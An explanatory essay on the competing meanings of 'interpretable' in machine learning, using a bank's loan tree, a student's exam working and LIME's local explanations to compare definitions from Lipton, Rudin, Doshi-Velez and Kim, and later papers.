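# What "interpretable" means, and whether a person explaining an exam answer counts

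## The exam example and the basic terms

In research on artificial intelligence, "interpretable" loosely means understandable to a person in some respect. People want interpretable systems for practical reasons. A bank may have to tell an applicant why its software refused a loan, and a chatbot's developers would like to know how it will behave before the public starts using it. But researchers have no agreed definition of the word, so two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is interpretable.

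An exchange from March 2020 shows how this happens. Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student working on ways to see inside AI systems, had posted an essay online about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He wanted developers to be able to examine a system before releasing it and find out whether it could cause a catastrophe, and he called the kind of understanding he hoped for "mechanistic". A commenter asked whether Filan would accept a distinction between mechanistic transparency and interpretability. The commenter took mechanistic transparency to mean understanding a program's internal structure and how it behaves on arbitrary inputs. (An input is a single case for the system to answer, such as one loan application or one exam question.) The commenter thought interpretability, in its more typical sense, was about why an AI system did something on one particular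 input.

### The two lists

The reader gave four examples of procedures that count as mechanistically transparent:

- A small decision tree, which reaches an answer by way of a few yes-no questions.
- Minimax, a rule for playing two-person games: for each move open to you, find the opponent's most damaging reply, and choose the move for which that damage is smallest.
- An explicit expected-utility maximiser with a simple utility function, meaning a program that scores every possible outcome with a short formula, weights each score by the probability of the outcome, and takes the action with the highest total.
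- Quicksort, a method for putting a list in order: pick one item, move everything smaller in front of it and everything larger behind it, then do the same to each of the two parts.

Three more examples, the reader suggested, are interpretable but not necessarily mechanistically transparent:

- A large decision tree, which works just as a small one does but has far more questions.
- K-nearest neighbours on two-dimensional input, a method that places each stored example on a flat map and gives a new case whichever label is most common among the *k* examples closest to it.
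- A person asked to show their work on an exam, who writes down steps leading to the answer.

The reader thought that the procedures on the first list are transparent mainly because they have a simple mathematical core. That seems right for quicksort, because anyone who understands the rule knows what it will do to any list. Nobody has a comparable rule for a person sitting an exam, but the person can still give a reason when asked. The reader then made the same point about a chess player explaining a move.

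The placement of k-nearest neighbours is surprising, because its rule is about as short as quicksort's. The reader did not explain it, but a likely reason is that you can't predict much about the method's behaviour from the rule alone. Its answers also depend on the stored examples, of which there may be thousands. For any one case, though, you can show on the map which neighbours determined the answer. That is presumably why the reader specified two dimensions, because cases with fifty facts each can't be plotted on a map.

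Filan agreed with the description of the mechanistic approach. But he said "interpretable" has "very little specific meaning", although most work is about particular inputs. He accepted that he would call some of the examples mechanistically transparent and others not, "depending on exactly how large the decision tree" is. He could not say whether they all count as interpretable.

Filan was willing to sort the seven items by whether they were mechanistically transparent, but not by whether they were interpretable. Under the reader's account, we can check for mechanistic transparency by asking whether anyone knows how the procedure behaves on an arbitrary input. People may still argue over borderline cases such as the tree, which appears on both lists in different sizes, since nobody in the exchange put a number on "large". The exchange includes no similar check for "interpretable". The phrase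 "about particular inputs" describes what most researchers happen to study, but doesn't specify how good an explanation of one answer must be or whether it has to be true.

Like Filan, the philosopher Räz finds it unclear what interpretability is, yet his *ML interpretability* treats decision trees as highly interpretable and sets out to explain why. A commenter on *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, an online essay that proposes its own definition, calls large decision trees uninterpretable and groups them with neural networks, the standard example of a system people can't follow. The essay's author replies that small trees are certainly interpretable and large ones much less so. These writers could all be right, because they may mean different things by "interpretable".

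The narrower term is vague too. In an episode of his podcast, AXRP (2023), Filan asked the researcher Neel Nanda what mechanistic interpretability is, and Nanda called it "an annoyingly fuzzy question". He began by comparing mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering software. Programmers write software as readable text, a machine translates the text into instructions that hardly anyone can read, and a reverse engineer tries to recover the text from the instructions. Researchers try to do something similar with neural networks. The analogy makes the aim clear but doesn't specify how much of the text they have to recover.

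### Models, trees and black boxes

Most of the systems in these arguments are models, which are procedures that take an input and return an answer. The details of a model usually come from data. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and training means setting those numbers so that the model's answers fit a collection of examples.

A decision tree is the easiest model to picture. Suppose a bank uses this one for small loans:

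1. Does the applicant earn more than $2,000 a month? If yes, go to question 2. If no, go to question 3.
2. Has the applicant missed a loan payment in the past two years? If yes, refuse. If no, approve.
3. Has someone else guaranteed the loan? If yes, approve. If no, refuse.

An applicant who earns $2,600 a month and missed a payment last spring answers yes to questions 1 and 2 and is refused. Those two questions and her answers are her path through the tree. She never reaches question 3, so a guarantor would not help her. The tree has only four paths, and a clerk could learn it in a minute. Some trees in practical use are nearly as simple. Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives the example of START, which emergency crews memorise and apply in seconds to sort patients by urgency.

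A person could have written the tree above by hand, but a program can also build one from records. According to Bau, the most popular method is CART, which dates from 1984. It looks for the question that best separates the examples into groups of one kind. It measures how mixed a group is by its Gini value, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each kind. For example, ten past borrowers, five of whom repaid, have a Gini value of 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. If an income threshold of $2,000 splits them into two groups of five, and four of the higher earners repaid but only one of the lower earners did, each group has a value of 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32, so the groups are less mixed than the original ten. The program compares many such questions and cut-off points, keeps the best, and repeats the process inside each group until the tree is as accurate as its user wants. The $2,000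 threshold is then a parameter that training has set. No person chose the questions, and with complicated records there may be thousands of them, but each applicant answers only those on her own path.

A neural network is a model made of many small units of arithmetic, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers coming in by its parameters, adds up the results, and passes a number on to the next layer. For example, a unit might receive the refused applicant's income in thousands, 2.6, and her count of missed payments, 1. With parameters of 0.8 and −1.5, it computes 0.8 × 2.6 − 1.5 × 1 = 0.58 and passes that on. Many networks use units that pass on zero whenever the total is negative. One unit is easy to understand, but large networks have millions or billions of parameters, and every answer depends on a great many of them at once. A language model is a neural network that has learned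 from a large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by predicting, adding the prediction to the text, and predicting again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models.

People often call a neural network a black box, meaning that they can see its answers but cannot follow how it reaches them. Secrecy can make a system a black box. If a bank refuses to show an applicant its three-question loan tree, the tree is a black box to her until she reads it. A harder case is a network that remains a black box even though nothing about it is secret. Its developers can read every parameter, repeat every calculation exactly, and change any number to see what happens, and they may still have no idea why it gave the answer it did. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in which someone studies a procedure for an hour or so, then has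 to apply it to new cases using only blank paper, without the description. If the procedure was a game-playing method that tries out possible continuations, the person could still play, slowly. If it was the parameters of an image-recognising network, the person would be stuck unless the network was small enough to memorise, because reading the numbers would not have taught them what the numbers do.

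A speaker in a conversation published by Lawfare compares a trained model to a horse. When the horse decides to stop, the rider isn't sure why, and the horse can't explain. The comparison holds for a network that returns only a label or a score. It fits a person less well, because a person asked for reasons will usually give some, which made the exam an interesting item for the second list.

### A student adds 36 and 59

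Suppose an exam asks for 36 + 59. A student answers 95, and under the sum she writes, "6 plus 9 is 15, carry the 1." Her brain is a black box to the teacher, and largely to her as well. But the teacher can read her working, and might want to use it to check the answer, to learn how she got it, or to predict her other answers.

Checking is the least demanding. The units column adds up to 15, so 5 goes in the answer and 1 carries to the tens, where 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The student left the tens column out of her working, but the teacher can fill it in. The answer is right, and the working would support that answer equally well if the student had copied the line from her neighbour.

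The line on her paper doesn't settle how she got 95. She may have added column by column, as the line suggests. Or she may have noticed that 59 is one short of 60, added 36 and 60 to get 96, and taken 1 away, all in her head. If she then wrote down the method from class because it earns marks, the paper would look exactly the same. The line is therefore good evidence that she knows about carrying, but weaker evidence that she carried here. A language model given this sum can produce the same line, which leaves the same question about how it got the answer.

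Both of these concern one input, the sum on the page, as does most interpretability work, according to Filan. To predict the student's other answers, the teacher has to go beyond that sum. Alan Turing's 1950 remark about learning machines, quoted by Bau, also fits here: the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" but may still be able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. A teacher who reads "carry the 1" will expect the student to answer 85 for 47 + 38, and will probably be right.

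How far that expectation extends depends on what the student means by her words. She may have learned to carry however many tens the column produces, or to carry a 1 whenever a column goes over nine. The two rules give the same answer for any sum of two numbers, because two digits and a carried 1 come to at most 19. They give different answers for 28 + 39 + 47. The units add up to 24, so a student following the first rule carries 2 and gets 114, while a student following the second carries 1 and gets 104. The teacher cannot tell from the working under 36 + 59 which rule the student learned.

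## Finding out which meaning of "interpretable" is in use

Suppose the bank replaces its three-question loan tree with a neural network. Hardly anyone could follow the network, so the bank also installs a second program that writes each refused applicant a letter of reasons, and its press office calls the whole system interpretable. You can find out what the press office means by asking five questions:

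1. What should people be able to understand: the network, its answer to one application, or something the network has learned about borrowers?
2. Who should be able to understand it?
3. How much time will they have?
4. What do they want the understanding for?
5. How would anyone notice if they had got it wrong?

A refused applicant has one letter and a few minutes to work out what to change before she applies again. If the letter gives her income as the reason, but the network refuses her again when she reapplies with a much higher income, the letter hasn't helped her. An auditor who suspects the network of treating women worse than men has months, and needs to know about all the applications. He can't learn much from a pile of letters, especially if nobody has compared them with what the network does. So the press office could be right about the applicant and wrong about the auditor.

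Most of these questions go back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which suggests that the explanation people need depends on whether they care about one decision or a general pattern, how long they can spend, and what they already know. Someone at a hospital bedside has to understand a recommendation quickly, while a scientist may be willing to spend hours on one. A specialist might prefer a somewhat larger model to the simplest one if it confirms facts she knows. The paper offers all of this as hypotheses to test in experiments.

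They also sorted the ways of checking a claim. The most direct is to watch real users do the real job, for example auditors looking for discrimination with and without the letters. An easier study gives volunteers a simplified task, such as predicting the system's answer. The easiest uses no people and measures a stand-in, such as the number of questions in a tree, but this makes sense only after studies with people have shown that the stand-in goes along with understanding. They advised matching the evidence to the claim. If the bank has measured only the length of its letters, it doesn't yet know whether they help people understand its decisions.

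### Transparency and post hoc explanation

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed research on interpretable models and found that many papers called a model interpretable without arguing for it. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the word was ill-defined and the claims had "a quasi-scientific character". He concluded that the word was ill-defined, because the researchers differed both in their aims and in what they built.

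He started with what people want. Developers normally grade a model by how often it gives the right answer on examples it did not see in training. People also ask for interpretability, which is a sign that this grade leaves out something they care about.

Trust is the stated goal of many papers. It might only mean confidence that the model will usually be right, which the grade already provides. Or it might mean willingness to hand over control, which also depends on which cases the model gets wrong. Handing over control makes nothing worse if the model errs only where people err too, but a model that fails on cases people find easy needs a supervisor.

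Other researchers hope to learn about causes. A model may pick up a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, and looking inside it might suggest a hypothesis for scientists to test, though the association alone can't prove causation. Others worry that conditions will change once the model is in use. Lipton describes a model of pneumonia deaths that gave patients with asthma a lower risk, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. The model's predictions matched the records, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to treat first might withdraw the care that had kept those patients alive.

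Sometimes people want more information than the answer contains. A doctoral student who asks her adviser where to send a paper learns little from the name of one conference, however good the adviser's judgement. Some people also want to check for unfairness. For example, courts use models to predict reoffending, and a high accuracy figure does little to rule out racial discrimination. Anyone contesting such a decision needs reasons specific enough to disprove if they are false.

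*The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which Lipton revised for publication in 2018, separates transparency from post hoc explanation. Transparency means being able to follow how the model itself works, and it can apply to the whole model, its parts or its training.

A whole model is transparent if a person can take an input and the parameters and work through every step to the answer in reasonable time. This property is called simulatability. The bank's old tree has it, but any kind of model, including a tree, can be too large to have it.

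The parts are transparent if someone can say in plain words what each input, parameter and calculation means, a property he calls decomposability. A question about missed payments easily meets this standard. Linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results, seem to meet it too because each weight looks like the strength of a connection, but a weight can change depending on which other inputs the model has. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity, presumably because the people most at risk are also the most likely to get vaccinated.

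Training is transparent if we understand the procedure well enough to predict how it will turn out. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training settles on a single solution, even for new data. They have no comparable guarantee for the methods that train deep neural networks, although those methods work.

A model can have one kind of transparency and lack the others. A linear model with thousands of obscure inputs still trains predictably, but nobody can work through its calculations or say what its weights mean. That is why Lipton rejects the popular claim that linear models are simply more interpretable than deep networks.

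A post hoc explanation of an answer comes from a different process than the one that produced the answer. It might be text, a picture, a list of similar past cases, or a description of what mattered for one input. Such explanations can be useful even if they don't reveal how the model works, and developers don't have to simplify the model to get them. They can also mislead. In one system that Lipton describes, one model learned to choose actions and a second learned to explain them by imitating human players' explanations. Training rewarded the second model for sounding like the players, so its explanations could be plausible without being faithful, that is, without correctly describing what caused the action. The bank's letters carry the same risk if the program that writes them learned from letters by human loan officers.

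"Humans exhibit none of these forms of transparency," Lipton writes. Nobody can step through the calculations in another person's brain, explain what each part does, or prove where that person's learning will lead. People can give reasons for their decisions, so if they are interpretable at all, it is in the post hoc sense. He adds that, for all we know, people decide by one process and explain by another. The reasons people give can also be false, as when universities attributed admissions decisions to an applicant's leadership or originality but had based them on race or gender.

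On this view, the student who wrote "carry the 1" is interpretable in the same sense as the bank's network with its letters. The comparison is fair if she did the sum in her head and wrote the line afterwards. If she worked column by column on the paper, the writing was part of how she got 95, so it doesn't clearly fit a scheme that classes all human explanation as post hoc.

Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, gives human explanations more credit. He is responding to critics who argue that human decisions aren't interpretable either, so we shouldn't ask more of machines. He replies that every speaker at the conference he was addressing could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they expected this to lead to a trip to California, because they know how society and the physical world work. A linear model is simple but gives no account of what its answers depend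 on in the world. He thinks nearly the opposite is true of a person, who is complex but can give such an account. Which of the two is more interpretable therefore depends on the sense of the word being used.

### Four definitions and the loan network

The best-known definitions differ on whether the bank's network, with its letters, is interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim call a system interpretable if it can explain or present what it does in terms a person understands. The network could meet this definition if applicants understand the letters. The wording doesn't require the letters to be true, although the tests Doshi-Velez and Kim propose would catch some false ones.

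They also say that a system needs to be interpretable when people can't fully write down what they want from it. A bank, for example, can forbid its network to use an applicant's sex, but it can't list in advance every indirect way the network might discriminate. An explanation might reveal one of them. They distinguish this problem from ordinary uncertainty that engineers can calculate, such as the error in an estimate of a missile's position. Software that sorts mail by postal code doesn't need to be interpretable, because its mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that it works.

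Tim Miller's 2019 definition is stricter. As Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report it in *Position* (2026), a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results and what causes them. A pleasant letter that names the wrong cause would not meet this definition.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, define the term differently, as the use of models to extract "relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data". On this definition, people use the network to understand borrowers. If the network has learned from a fluke in the old records, a letter that describes the network perfectly will still be wrong about borrowers, which is a failure of predictive accuracy. If the network has correctly learned that missed payments matter but the letter is about income, the letter lacks descriptive accuracy. The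 knowledge must also be relevant to a particular audience. In genomics, for instance, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different account of the same model.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would not call the network interpretable, however good its letters were. She thinks no definition can suit every field, because what helps in one is useless in another. But she says developers usually make a model interpretable by restricting its form, so that it is useful to someone or consistent with something known about the subject. A lender might require, for example, that an extra missed payment never improves an applicant's score. The network with its letters is a black box with a second model attached to explain it, a kind of system she wants people to stop using for serious decisions.

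She argues that the second model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the first perfectly, the bank wouldn't need the first. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the applicant can't tell whether hers is among them. Even if the models always gave the same answers, the second could still give the wrong reasons. Models that predict rearrest typically use age and criminal history, which in American data are correlated with race. A second model could reproduce most of their predictions using race. Its explanation would then wrongly attribute a black defendant's prediction to his race, which the original model never used.

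The argument works well against second models that copy the first, but less well against explanations that are merely incomplete, because "you were refused on account of the missed payment" can be true without reproducing the network. Rudin replies that explanations often omit so much that they make no sense. For instance, a picture showing which part of a photograph a network relied on may look almost the same whether the network's label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". She also denies that the bank has to choose between accuracy and a readable model. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant, but a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicts rearrest equally well.

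### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

Writers who want more precision often add a second word, "explainable", but they disagree on how it relates to "interpretable". Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found three positions. Some writers hold that every interpretable model is explainable, because a model with transparent workings can explain its answers by default. Others hold that every explainable model is interpretable, but that some interpretable models give no valid explanation, because an explanation has to be correct and often has to identify a cause. A third group uses the words interchangeably. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey of work on brain scans, also reports that many researchers treat the words as synonyms while many others draw a clear distinction.

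Rudin's usage fits none of the three. She says the field calls a black box explainable when it has a second model attached, but she does not consider such a system interpretable. Some readers will therefore accept "our system is explainable but not interpretable" as an ordinary description, while others will think it contradicts itself.

Zhong proposes defining both words by what people do. Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can get a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make an event understandable. An analyst interprets the network and writes an account, which the applicant then has to interpret. Separating these steps makes it clear that the analyst may understand the network perfectly and still write a letter the applicant misreads. But "meaningful" depends on the observer, and Zhong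 says the definitions are not measurement scales.

### Attempts in 2026 to fix the meaning

Barbiero and colleagues think informal definitions are the problem, because nobody can work out from them how to build an interpretable model. They propose four conditions, which they call symmetries because each requires something to stay the same when something else changes. A model is interpretable for a given user if it meets all four.

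They start from a person's ability to predict the model's answers. For example, a model might receive two numbers, X₁ and X₂, each either 0 or 1, and give the probability that a third number, Y, is 1. The user thinks in words, so she needs a translation in which X₁ stands for whether a digit is a one, X₂ for whether it is red, and Y for whether it is even.

| X₁ | X₂ | Probability that Y = 1 | In the user's words |
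|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Not a one, red: even |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Not a one, not red: even |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A one, not red: not even |

You can get from an input to an answer in words by two routes. For the input (0, 0), you can run the model, get Y = 1, and translate that as "even". Or you can translate the input first, as "not a one, not red", and ask the user what she expects. If her rule is "everything except a one is even", she also says "even", so the routes agree. They also agree on the other two rows. If her rule were "red digits are even", they would disagree on (0, 0). If *f* is the model, *h* is the user's rule and *t* is the translation, the routes always agree when *h*(*t*(*x*)) = *t*(*f*(*x*)) for every input *x*. This condition is called inference equivariance.

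They consider this condition essential, since a user whose expectations differ from the model's answers misunderstands the model. But they give three reasons why it isn't enough.

One problem is that nobody can check the table for inputs of a realistic size. Even for black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, it would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, which would take about 40 trillion years to check at a billion rows a second. Barbiero and colleagues wrongly say that this table would have more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. The usual estimate is around 10⁸⁰ atoms, and the table would exceed that only if the images were at least 17 by 17 pixels.

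The translation may also be bad, so that the user's words don't mean what the model's numbers represent. Finally, matching answers don't show that the user understands what happens inside. Suppose one program computes Y as 1 − X₁, and another as (1 − X₁)X₂ + (1 − X₁)(1 − X₂). The two always give the same answer, and the user's rule predicts both. But the second program handles red digits and other digits separately, so if a programmer later edits one half, its answers may begin to depend on colour, and a user who could only predict answers would have had no warning of this.

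The other three conditions respond to these problems. Information invariance is meant to shrink the table by requiring the model to condense its input to the facts that matter for the answer. Once you know those facts, the rest of the input adds no information about the answer. If all that matters in an image is whether the digit is a one, the table shrinks from 2¹⁰⁰ rows to two. Concept-closure invariance requires the translation to keep each word attached to the same things, so "black" can be translated into French as "noir" but not as "un". Decision trees that split on individual pixels fail this condition because no human concept corresponds to one pixel. Structural invariance requires the model to have a form the user can reason about. A student who knows only straight-line relationships will not understand a model that squares its inputs, but a researcher may.

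The old loan tree meets all of these conditions well for a bank clerk. It uses few facts, the clerk knows what each one means, and yes-no questions are a familiar form. But this result depends on the clerk, and someone still has to find out which concepts and forms of reasoning he has.

A follow-up paper, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, June 2026), changed the list. It starts from three premises about a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. First, each word must have the same meaning in the model as it has for the user. Second, nothing outside those concepts may change the answer, so if the model calls something an apple because it is small and round, the background of the picture mustn't matter. Third, the rules must be manageable, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions. Predicting the model's output, previously a premise, is now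 one of the things a user might want to do. Barbiero and colleagues also built language models on these premises that perform as well as equivalent opaque ones, which supports Rudin's view that accuracy needn't suffer.

Physicists, by contrast, want to know whether a model has found any physics. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) therefore uses "interpretable" for a model's structure and "explainable" for its scientific content. A model is interpretable if you can read off, at least roughly, how it gets from inputs to outputs. It is explainable if you can connect this to what the field already knows. Newton's law of gravity is both, and it would be just as interpretable with the wrong value for the gravitational constant. An image network may be interpretable without being explainable if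 researchers can display the patterns it has learned but can't relate them to anything physical. The same could be true of the loan tree, since anyone can read its $2,000 threshold but there may be no economic reason for that figure.

Gambhir and colleagues say that models which are explainable but not interpretable don't generally exist, because you have to understand something of what a model does before you can connect it to physics. A black box paired with a second model that copies its answers isn't a counterexample, because copying answers isn't explaining in their sense. The distinction is useful where there is an established theory to compare the model with, but a lender has much less theory to use.

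In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) don't redefine "interpretable" but propose a test for interpretability research: whether a finding about a model leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside the field. They rate work on how exactly it specifies the action and how much evidence there is that the action helps. Saying that a result "could inform safety research" rates low on both. They also want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary ones, such as rewording a language model's instructions or training it further. On one benchmark, AxBench, the ordinary methods often did better at steering a model's behaviour.

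The bank can use their list of audiences. Developers may need to know which training examples did harm, auditors want summaries of the whole system, and an applicant needs a reason in everyday terms. But an explanation can be useful without being true. A letter that tells every refused applicant to pay off her debts might improve many people's chances while describing the network wrongly. Orgad and colleagues recognise this and propose separate checks of whether an explanation is faithful. They also accept David Bau's point that nobody can predict which lines of research will be useful, so they don't require every study to pass.

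### Does anyone need a single definition?

Lipton complained in 2016 that the word "interpretable" was too loose for anyone to test the claims made with it, and the disagreements that Zhong describes ten years later suggest that it still is. Doshi-Velez and Kim are a little more forgiving. They grant that researchers' intuitions about which models are understandable are reasonable, since researchers are human too, but intuition isn't enough to determine whether a model with few inputs is more interpretable than one that relies on a few typical examples. Lipton's remedy, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is for each claim to specify its own definition, and neither objection shows that the field must settle on a single one. For example, researchers can test the claim that a clerk can work through a particular decision tree in a minute, even if others use "interpretable" differently.

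Kevin Murphy goes further in a 2023 book, arguing, as Barbiero and colleagues report, that "there is no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be", because what counts depends on the user and the task. They reply that their definition can be universal because its conditions include the user, even though the results vary from person to person. This is a fair reply to the word "mathematical", but two people can still accept the same four conditions and disagree about a model because they have different users in mind. In a follow-up, Barbiero and colleagues also concede that other premises would yield other theories of interpretability, much as changing Euclid's postulates yields other geometries. Murphy appears to be right that no single standard will do for everyone, although a formal definition for a stated kind of user may still be worth having.

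Another option is to drop the word and talk about the goals behind it, as the philosopher Maya Krishnan proposes in *Against Interpretability*. Lipton comes close to this when he says that researchers must "move past the word interpretable", decide which definitions matter and ask doctors and other users what they want. Grote similarly argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that in medicine, a model's opacity is a problem only to the extent that it stops the model from working on new patients or stops doctors from making good decisions with it. If a hospital can ensure both through careful trials, it may not need to see inside the model.

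This seems right for goals that people can measure directly. It is less convincing for fairness or safety, where people wanted to look inside the network because nobody could write the goal down completely. Even if the bank's auditor never uses the word "interpretable", he still has to find kinds of discrimination that he didn't think to test for, and he may need to understand the network to do that. The press office has an easier task, because it could say that nine in ten applicants who made the change their letter suggested got a loan the next time. Anyone with access to the bank's records could check that claim, and it doesn't imply that the auditor can understand the network.

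## Explaining one answer or every answer

The refused applicant wants to know why the bank's network rejected her application, while the auditor wants to know how it handles all applications. Researchers call an explanation of one answer local and an explanation of how a system behaves on all inputs global. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, write the model as *f*, an input as *x* and the answer as *f*(*x*). An explanation method *e* can produce *e*(*f*(*x*)), which explains the answer, or *e*(*f*), which explains the model.

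Papers use "interpretable" both for explaining one answer and for explaining every answer, so the word in a title doesn't tell you which the paper will do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes one line of interpretability research that asked why a model made a particular decision, and a later one that asked how a model solves a whole class of problems. Nauta and colleagues searched paper titles for words beginning with "explain" or "interpret", treated the two as synonyms, and found methods of both kinds.

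### How LIME explains one answer

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which is still among the best-known local methods. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works on any model, because it only needs to give the model inputs and read its answers. LIME is based on the idea that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole but still behave simply near one input.

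Suppose a spam filter gives the two-word message "free prize" a score of 0.9, meaning a 90% probability of spam. LIME explains the score in four steps:

1. Perturb the input. LIME makes altered copies of the message by deleting words at random. Here the possible copies are "free", "prize" and an empty message.
2. Query the model. It runs the copies through the filter, which gives them 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1.
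3. Weight nearby cases. Each copy gets a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a simple model. LIME looks for a short formula that reproduces the scores, and mistakes on heavily weighted copies count for more.

In this example, all four scores exactly fit a formula that starts at 0.1, adds 0.5 if "free" is present and 0.3 if "prize" is present. The explanation is that "free" contributed 0.5 and "prize" 0.3. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

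With longer messages no short formula fits perfectly, so LIME has to trade accuracy against length. It chooses the explanation

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ L(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*) ].

*G* is a family of simple models, such as formulas that add up weights, and "argmin" means the member of the family for which the bracket is smallest. Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set a limit on the number of words in the formula and made the penalty infinite above it. L measures how badly *g* imitates the model near *x*:

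L = Σ πₓ(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))², where πₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²).

Here *z* is an altered copy, *z′* is a list of ones and zeros recording which words it kept, and *D* is its distance from the original. The number σ sets how fast the weights fall with distance. A copy at distance σ has a weight of about 0.37 and one at 2σ about 0.018, so a mistake on the nearer copy counts about twenty times as much.

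One of their demonstrations used a model that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. It was right on 94% of posts that were not in its training data. But when they explained one of its answers, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Explaining a single answer had pointed to a fault in the whole model, but they had to count the training examples containing the word to see how widespread the fault was.

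### A correct explanation that misleads elsewhere

A model that multiplies two numbers, *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂, gives 6 at the input (2, 3). Raising *x*₁ by 0.1 increases the answer to 6.3, so the local weight on *x*₁ is 3. Raising *x*₂ by 0.1 instead increases it to 6.2, so the weight on *x*₂ is 2. The original LIME works with words and patches that are either present or absent, but the same fitting works with numbers. Samples spread evenly around (2, 3) would give these weights and the formula *g* = 3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 6.

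| Input | The model's answer | The formula fitted at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| (2.1, 3.1) | 6.51 | 6.5 |
| (2, −3) | −6 | −6 |
| (3, −3) | −9 | −3 |

Near (2, 3) the formula is almost perfect. At (2, −3) the correct weight on *x*₁ is −3, because raising *x*₁ makes the answer smaller, while the weight on *x*₂ is still 2. The formula happens to give the right answer at (2, −3), but it predicts that raising *x*₁ from 2 to 3 will lift the answer from −6 to −3, when the answer actually drops to −9. Someone who tested the formula only at (2, −3) might wrongly conclude that it applied everywhere.

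The bank could easily run into this problem. Suppose its network counts a long borrowing history in favour of people who repaid on time and against people who didn't. A letter telling one applicant that her long history helped her would be true. But her neighbour, who has missed several payments, would be wrong to take out more loans because of it.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that an explanation can be faithful near one input without being faithful globally, and that features which matter overall may not matter locally. They also warned that a model may be so nonlinear, even close to the input, that no simple formula describes it. In that case, LIME can measure how well its formula fits the altered copies and show the user the result. The method also cannot detect some behaviour. For example, if a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, greying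 out patches will not reveal this.

To give people a view of the whole model, they proposed showing a small, representative set of local explanations that don't repeat one another. For the multiplying model, explanations at (2, 3) and (2, −3) would reveal that the weight on *x*₁ can change sign. Explanations at (2, 3) and (4, 5) would not, since all the weights there are positive. Researchers can also turn many local explanations into a global one by averaging an effect over a whole dataset, as Calderon and Reichart (2024) point out in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*. But the weights on *x*₁ at (2, 3) and (2, −3) average to zero, which suggests that *x*₁ doesn't matter, even though it matters a great deal at both points. So a global summary can mislead people about individual answers.

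LIME's explanations also depend on which copies it happens to draw, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this random sampling as a source of uncertainty in them. For example, if we fit a formula to the multiplying model using only (2, 3), (3, 3) and (2, 4), the weights are 3 and 2. If we replace (2, 4) with (3, 4), they become 3 and 3. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this kind of noise because distant samples count for little, and they drew thousands of copies rather than three. Drawing more samples reduces the noise, but it doesn't help with choosing σ, which determines what counts as nearby, or with deciding how to alter the input. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) still lists the choice of such settings among the field's open problems, and gives LIME's method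 of perturbation as an example.

### Explaining an answer by similar cases

K-nearest neighbours doesn't need a second model to explain its answers. Suppose the bank plots its past borrowers by monthly income, in thousands of dollars, and number of missed payments. The applicant earns $2,600 a month and has missed one payment, and the bank looks at the three borrowers closest to her.

| Past borrower | Income | Missed payments | Distance from applicant | Outcome |
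|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 1 | 0.10 | Did not repay |
| B | 2.8 | 1 | 0.20 | Repaid |
| C | 2.4 | 2 | 1.02 | Did not repay |
| D | 4.0 | 0 | 1.72 | Repaid |

Two of the three nearest borrowers, A and C, did not repay, so the bank refuses her. "You resemble A, B and C, and most of them didn't repay" is a complete and faithful explanation of the refusal, because those three cases decided it. She can also challenge the refusal by showing that A's record belongs to somebody else. If the bank deletes that record, D becomes her third neighbour, two of the three have repaid, and she gets the loan.

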